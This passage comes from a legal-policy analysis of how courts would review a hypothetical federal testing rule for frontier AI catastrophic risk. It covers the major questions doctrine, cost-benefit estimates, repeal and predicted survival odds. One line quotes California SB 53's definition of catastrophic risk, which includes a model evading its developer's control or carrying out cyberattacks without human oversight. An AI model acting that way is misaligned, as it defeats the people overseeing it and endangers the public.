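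The company's supporters had the better argument under ordinary review, where judges decide for themselves what a statute means. But an ultra vires challenge requires a clear violation, and the order probably would have survived one because its legal theory was uncertain rather than clearly wrong. Constitutional claims, including free speech claims, would have been separate.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in June, arguing that the order exceeded the export-control and emergency-powers statutes (MLex 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). Commerce soon let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press, and lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Legion then dropped its suit, as its law firm confirmed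 (Spencer Fane 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

The administration's framework for reviewing models before release would be hard to challenge for another reason, which is that a program that imposes no legal duty normally isn't a final agency action. President Trump's June 2026 executive order called the framework voluntary and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. A writer for Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory version that lacked a plausible basis in statute.

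The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only, because the June order showed developers what could happen if they refused. The R Street Institute, which usually favors lighter regulation, describes the order against Anthropic as the preclearance regime that the president had disclaimed. The D.C. Circuit has sometimes reviewed supposedly nonbinding guidance that an agency treated as binding in practice, so a developer with proof of threats might persuade the court to hear its case. But the developer would have to sue the government that was about to review its next model, and it would have little to cite, since the framework was still unpublished in October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

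This creates odd incentives. A department that publishes its estimates and takes comments can lose in court because one estimate is weak, while Commerce caused the worldwide withdrawal of two models without publishing any estimate. But export controls can't replace the $2 billion rule, because they restrict transfers to foreigners and don't directly require developers to test models they sell to Americans or prepare for accidents in the United States.

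### Whether Congress authorized the rule

The challenger would next invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read a vague or old statute as giving an agency vast new power. The Supreme Court first applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Brookings warns that the doctrine could obstruct AI regulation.

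The Court's latest major decision on the doctrine is less threatening. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that an emergency-powers law did not authorize the president's tariffs, but only three justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, Max Sarinsky concludes that at least five justices would apply it, if at all, only to a claim of power that is unprecedented, transforms the agency's role *and* has vast economic and political significance. He also thinks most justices treat the doctrine as a guide to the best reading of a statute, not as a requirement that statutes be especially explicit.

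An agency that based the AI rule on an old product-safety law could be vulnerable on all three counts. Cost alone probably wouldn't trigger the doctrine, since $2 billion is under 0.01% of national output. But Justice Gorsuch has suggested that "billions of dollars" in private costs might be enough, and the three dissenters in the tariff case appeared to think significance alone could suffice outside foreign affairs. The challenger could therefore start with up to four sympathetic votes.

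Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), expects the major questions doctrine to matter less than once seemed likely. But Thorlin, in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026), thinks the Court's rulings have left only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The hypothetical rule could survive under either view. Congress has told the department to regulate developers of the most capable models, so the doctrine would matter mainly if the department stretched that power, for example by using a testing requirement to ban open-weight releases.

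The statute's language on cost would matter more. If Congress asked for "adequate protection", as it did for nuclear plants, the department might not have to weigh costs when setting the minimum level of safety. If Congress authorized "appropriate" safeguards, *Michigan* would require the department to consider whether they were worth the expense. The rest of this section assumes Congress used "appropriate".

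### The probability and the share of risk removed

The department's 1-in-100 yearly probability comes mostly from the epidemic forecasts. A challenger would attack the forecasters' record, since AI matched top virologists at laboratory troubleshooting years before most of the forecasters expected. The challenger would argue that if they were so wrong about something anyone could check, they shouldn't be trusted about an epidemic that has never happened.

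The department would answer that they had misjudged the speed of AI progress, not the danger that would follow from it. It would cite *Baltimore Gas*, where the Supreme Court deferred to predictions at the frontiers of science. It should win this point if, before the comment period closed, it published the questions, the spread of answers and its reasons for choosing 1 in 100. It would probably lose if it relied instead on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose question about extinction had no time limit.

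The assumption that the rule removes 20% of the risk is much more vulnerable to challenge. At the central probability and loss, the rule breaks even if it removes 14% of the risk, and the department has no study that could distinguish a 14% reduction from a 10% one. The challenger would add that leading developers already test their models, so the rule might change little. In *Business Roundtable*, the SEC lost partly because it hadn't properly considered how much protection existing regulation provided.

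The department would do best to defend each part of the rule separately. It could show how often outside testers find dangerous abilities that a developer missed, how often the developer then fixes the problem, and which developers skip the tests. It could also use Judge Sentelle's reasoning that an agency may regulate to obtain data it lacks. But that reasoning supports a cheap reporting requirement better than it supports $2 billion of testing and security.

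If a court rejected the rule because of its numbers, this would be the most likely reason. The department could lower that legal risk by requiring reports and basic tests first, then adding the most expensive security measures once the reports showed what those measures would achieve. This would delay some protection, but it would give a court firmer evidence to review than a percentage chosen by officials.

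### The choice of disaster and benefits without a price

A challenger would accuse the department of picking whichever disaster made the rule pass. The accusation has force, because a larger disaster makes the rule easier to justify without any new evidence about AI. The department could answer by analyzing several sizes of disaster and showing what happens when it leaves out the largest. Here is an illustration, using the department's central probability for the middle row and assumed probabilities for the others:

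| Disaster | Yearly probability | Benefit if the rule removes 20% | Benefit if it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion cyberattack | 1 in 50 | $400 million | $200 million |
| 100,000 American deaths | 1 in 100 | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 1 million American deaths | 1 in 2,000 | $1.4 billion | $710 million |
| Total | | $4.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Total without the largest disaster | | $3.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

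If the rule removes a fifth of the risk, it passes the cost-benefit test even without counting the largest disaster, and the accusation is much weaker. If it removes a tenth, it passes only because the analysis includes that disaster, which has an assumed probability of 1 in 2,000. A court would probably accept the first case and examine the second much more skeptically.

The department could describe extinction in words instead of assigning it a dollar value. The challenger would quote Judge Smith's complaint in the asbestos case about unquantified benefits used as a "trump card", and the department would quote Judge Sentelle's view that agencies needn't measure the immeasurable. The outcome would depend largely on how far the priced benefits fell short of the rule's $2 billion cost. If they were $1.8 billion, avoiding a small chance of extinction could reasonably justify the remaining $200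 million. If they were $400 million, the unpriced benefit would have to justify four-fifths of the cost, and the rule would probably fail in the Fifth Circuit and might fail in the D.C. Circuit too.

### Side effects, delay and whose lives count

The asbestos decision would also help a challenger who submitted credible evidence that the rule creates its own risks. Work might move to careless developers abroad, or people might die because a medical tool was delayed. Even a modest shift abroad could cancel the surplus in the central case. The department would need to estimate such shifts or explain why it couldn't. A court would probably defer to a reasonable answer, but the department would likely lose if it gave none.

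A related objection is that the department should have waited. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* argues for "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while gathering evidence about AI. Its model is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress largely barred safety regulation of space tourism until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, but it kept launch licenses and required operators to warn passengers of the risks. The industry grew, and regulators learned from the flights.

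This argument is good for rules about ordinary AI harms, which will produce plenty of evidence, but weaker for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Space tourists can consent to the danger, and engineers can learn from a crash that kills a few people. The victims of an engineered epidemic wouldn't have consented, and the serious incident that ended the forbearance could be the catastrophe itself. The department should still explain what it could learn by waiting a year, and a court would probably accept that explanation if it addressed near misses and test results as well as disasters.

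The outcome could depend on whether the department may count foreign lives. If only a fifth of the epidemic's victims were American, counting only Americans would cut the central benefit to about $570 million, far below the cost. The Seventh Circuit let an agency count global climate damage in the refrigerator case, but carbon emitted anywhere affects the whole climate, whereas an epidemic might stay abroad. The 2003 Circular tells agencies to focus on benefits to Americans and report others separately. The rule would be much safer if its domestic benefits alone exceeded its cost; otherwise, it would need support in the statute for counting foreign lives. The department should also exclude people not yet born from its main estimate. Courts have accepted lower discount rates for later generations, but no court has had to put a dollar value on the billions of lives that extinction would prevent.

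The challenger's weakest argument would probably be that the department departed from the Circular. Nobody can sue to enforce the Circular, and it allows departures if the department gives reasons. The discount rate makes little difference because the rule's costs and benefits both recur every year. An adjustment for risk aversion could matter, because a multiplier of 4 would turn a $570 million benefit into $2.3 billion. A court would be right to distrust a rule that passed the cost-benefit test only with that multiplier. If the department reported the unadjusted result first, the court shouldn't strike down the rule for the departure alone.

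### Three records, and a prediction

The same rule could reach a court with three different kinds of support. In the weakest record, the department multiplies a survey's estimate of the chance of extinction by $4.8 quadrillion and notes that the product exceeds $2 billion. In a stronger record, it asks experts about each step of several moderate disasters, publishes the range of their answers, and uses break-even analysis to show how much the rule must achieve. In the third, it presents that same analysis under a statute in which Congress has named the catastrophe.

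California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, shows what such a definition could look like. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
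- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some harms, such as those from information already publicly available in a similar form. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, so complying with it costs much less than complying with the hypothetical rule would.

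If a federal statute contained this definition, the industry couldn't claim that Congress had never thought about AI-assisted weapons, or that an unprecedented disaster was outside the department's concern. But it could still argue that a particular risk was too speculative to be "foreseeable and material". The definition also wouldn't show that the rule was worth its cost. Preventing fifty deaths is worth $710 million at $14.2 million each, so the rule would have to prevent almost three such incidents a year to justify its $2 billion cost. Congress could help much more by ordering specific precautions, as it ordered the conflict minerals rule.

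The following chances are predictions, not findings from cases. The EPA's record offers a useful base rate to start from, since 36% of its challenged major rules survived whole and 62% survived if mixed results are counted.

| Record | Most exposed point | Rough chance that the rule survives mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Bare probability times an enormous loss | Nothing connects the rule to a reduction in risk | 10% |
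| Break-even analysis, structured expert judgment and moderate scenarios | The share of risk removed | 50% |
| The same analysis under a statute that names the risk | Whether each precaution is worth its cost | 70% |

The third record is most likely to survive review because the legislature, not the agency, has decided that the danger deserves attention. The second has only even odds because there is so little evidence of effectiveness. Better evidence that testing works could improve its chances more than another survey of the probability of disaster. The first could occasionally succeed before a very deferential panel.

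### Deference, numbers or precaution

Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule would probably rate the agency's chances higher. In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), they argue that agencies decide with limited time, money and information, and can have good reasons for choices that look arbitrary in isolation. If no evidence favors 1 in 100 over 1 in 200, an agency that must act still has to pick a number, and it can't give a judge a reason for that exact number. More research might not help, and delay has its own risks. They also argue that the Supreme Court has in practice been far more deferential than *State Farm*'s reputation suggests, and that *Baltimore Gas* is a better guide to its behavior.

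Masur and Posner would have courts require agencies to quantify costs and benefits where they can. Otherwise, they warn, an agency can defend a pollution rule by saying that pollution is harmful and less harm is good, which would justify any pollution rule. An agency regulating AI could likewise say that catastrophes are terrible and a lower chance of one is better. Even a poor estimate lets a judge see what the agency assumed and whether it assumed the same thing elsewhere. Masur and Posner would still let the agency choose between conflicting studies, so their approach doesn't require certainty about the probability of a catastrophe.

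Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, argues for precaution when nobody can assign probabilities. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he defends a limited use of the maximin rule, under which a government picks the policy with the least bad worst case. Maximin makes most sense when the worst case is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. A $2 billion regulation to prevent the loss of millions of lives seems to fit. Insisting on an expected value there could mean doing nothing about a disaster merely because it was hard to study. Sunstein has also suggested that a court would uphold even a $600 million regulation against financial crises without a figure for its benefits.

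Sunstein's case is appealing, but the AI rule only partly satisfies it. The rule would make the worst case somewhat less likely, by an unknown amount, but would not eliminate it. Slowing AI could also have a terrible worst case, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. Break-even analysis backed by upper or lower bounds, which Sunstein offers agencies in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), is more practical for court. If the department could show that the rule removes at least 5% of the risk, a judge would know that an epidemic with a yearly probability of about 1 in 35 would be enough on its own to justify the rule.

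Courts will probably mix these approaches. Gersen and Vermeule best explain how judges should treat the probability, which neither side can prove. But most challenges end in the courts of appeals, and *Ohio v. EPA* suggests that even the Supreme Court now expects agencies to answer objections fully, so Masur and Posner are the better guide to how judges will treat compliance costs, voluntary testing and substitutes, where evidence exists. Sunstein's argument may be more useful for persuading Congress to act than for winning a case under a statute that uses the word "appropriate".

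### When the agency repeals or refuses a rule

Suppose a new administration repeals the rule and counts the lost benefits as zero. A court would apply the same test it applied to the original rule, because *State Farm* itself concerned a repeal. The department would have to explain why a risk it once put at 1 in 100 no longer counts. If it said only that the risk was uncertain, it would probably lose, because the Ninth Circuit's carbon decision would be strong precedent against it, at least where the credible estimates were all above zero.

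A more careful repeal would probably survive review. The department could adopt a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, explain why it now trusted the lower forecasts, and value the lost protection at $284 million a year, well below the $2 billion saved. It could also keep the 1 in 100 estimate and show that, because of voluntary testing, the rule now removes only 5% of the risk, which would make the benefit $710 million a year. Courts would defer to a well-explained estimate whether it was high or low. Defenders of the rule should therefore put evidence of its effectiveness into the record while it is in force.

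Opponents of the repeal would also need a plaintiff with standing to sue. A company that sold testing services to developers might qualify, since it would lose business under the repeal. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge carmaker regulations that would reduce fuel sales, and similar reasoning could apply here. The company would still have to show that the statute was meant to protect interests like its own.

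An agency that never adopts a rule is much harder to challenge. People can petition for one and sue if the agency refuses, as Livermore notes happened in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA because the agency's reasons for refusing had little to do with the statutory question of danger, but the Court also described review of such refusals as "extremely limited". A department that rejected an AI petition because it considered catastrophe impossible would be vulnerable in court. One that said it was busy with more urgent risks would usually be safe, unless the statute required it to act once it found a danger.

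Livermore notes that courts generally won't strike down a decision because the agency could have done more good by working on something else. Nobody could use ordinary review to object that Commerce had treated the tail risk as zero when it lifted the export controls, because the exemption also covers loosening controls. Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a regular review of catastrophic risks to find precautions that agencies have neglected. The review could build on the "prompt letters" that OIRA sent under President George W. Bush, which urged agencies to consider worthwhile rules they weren't pursuing.

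Such a review would create pressure but no duty that a court could enforce. Congress could create such a duty by ordering the department to issue a testing rule by a fixed date. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but can't order it to pursue a broad goal such as safety. Even with a deadline, the court could only make the department issue a rule. The department would still choose the probability, and could write a much weaker rule if it had good reasons to think the risk was small.
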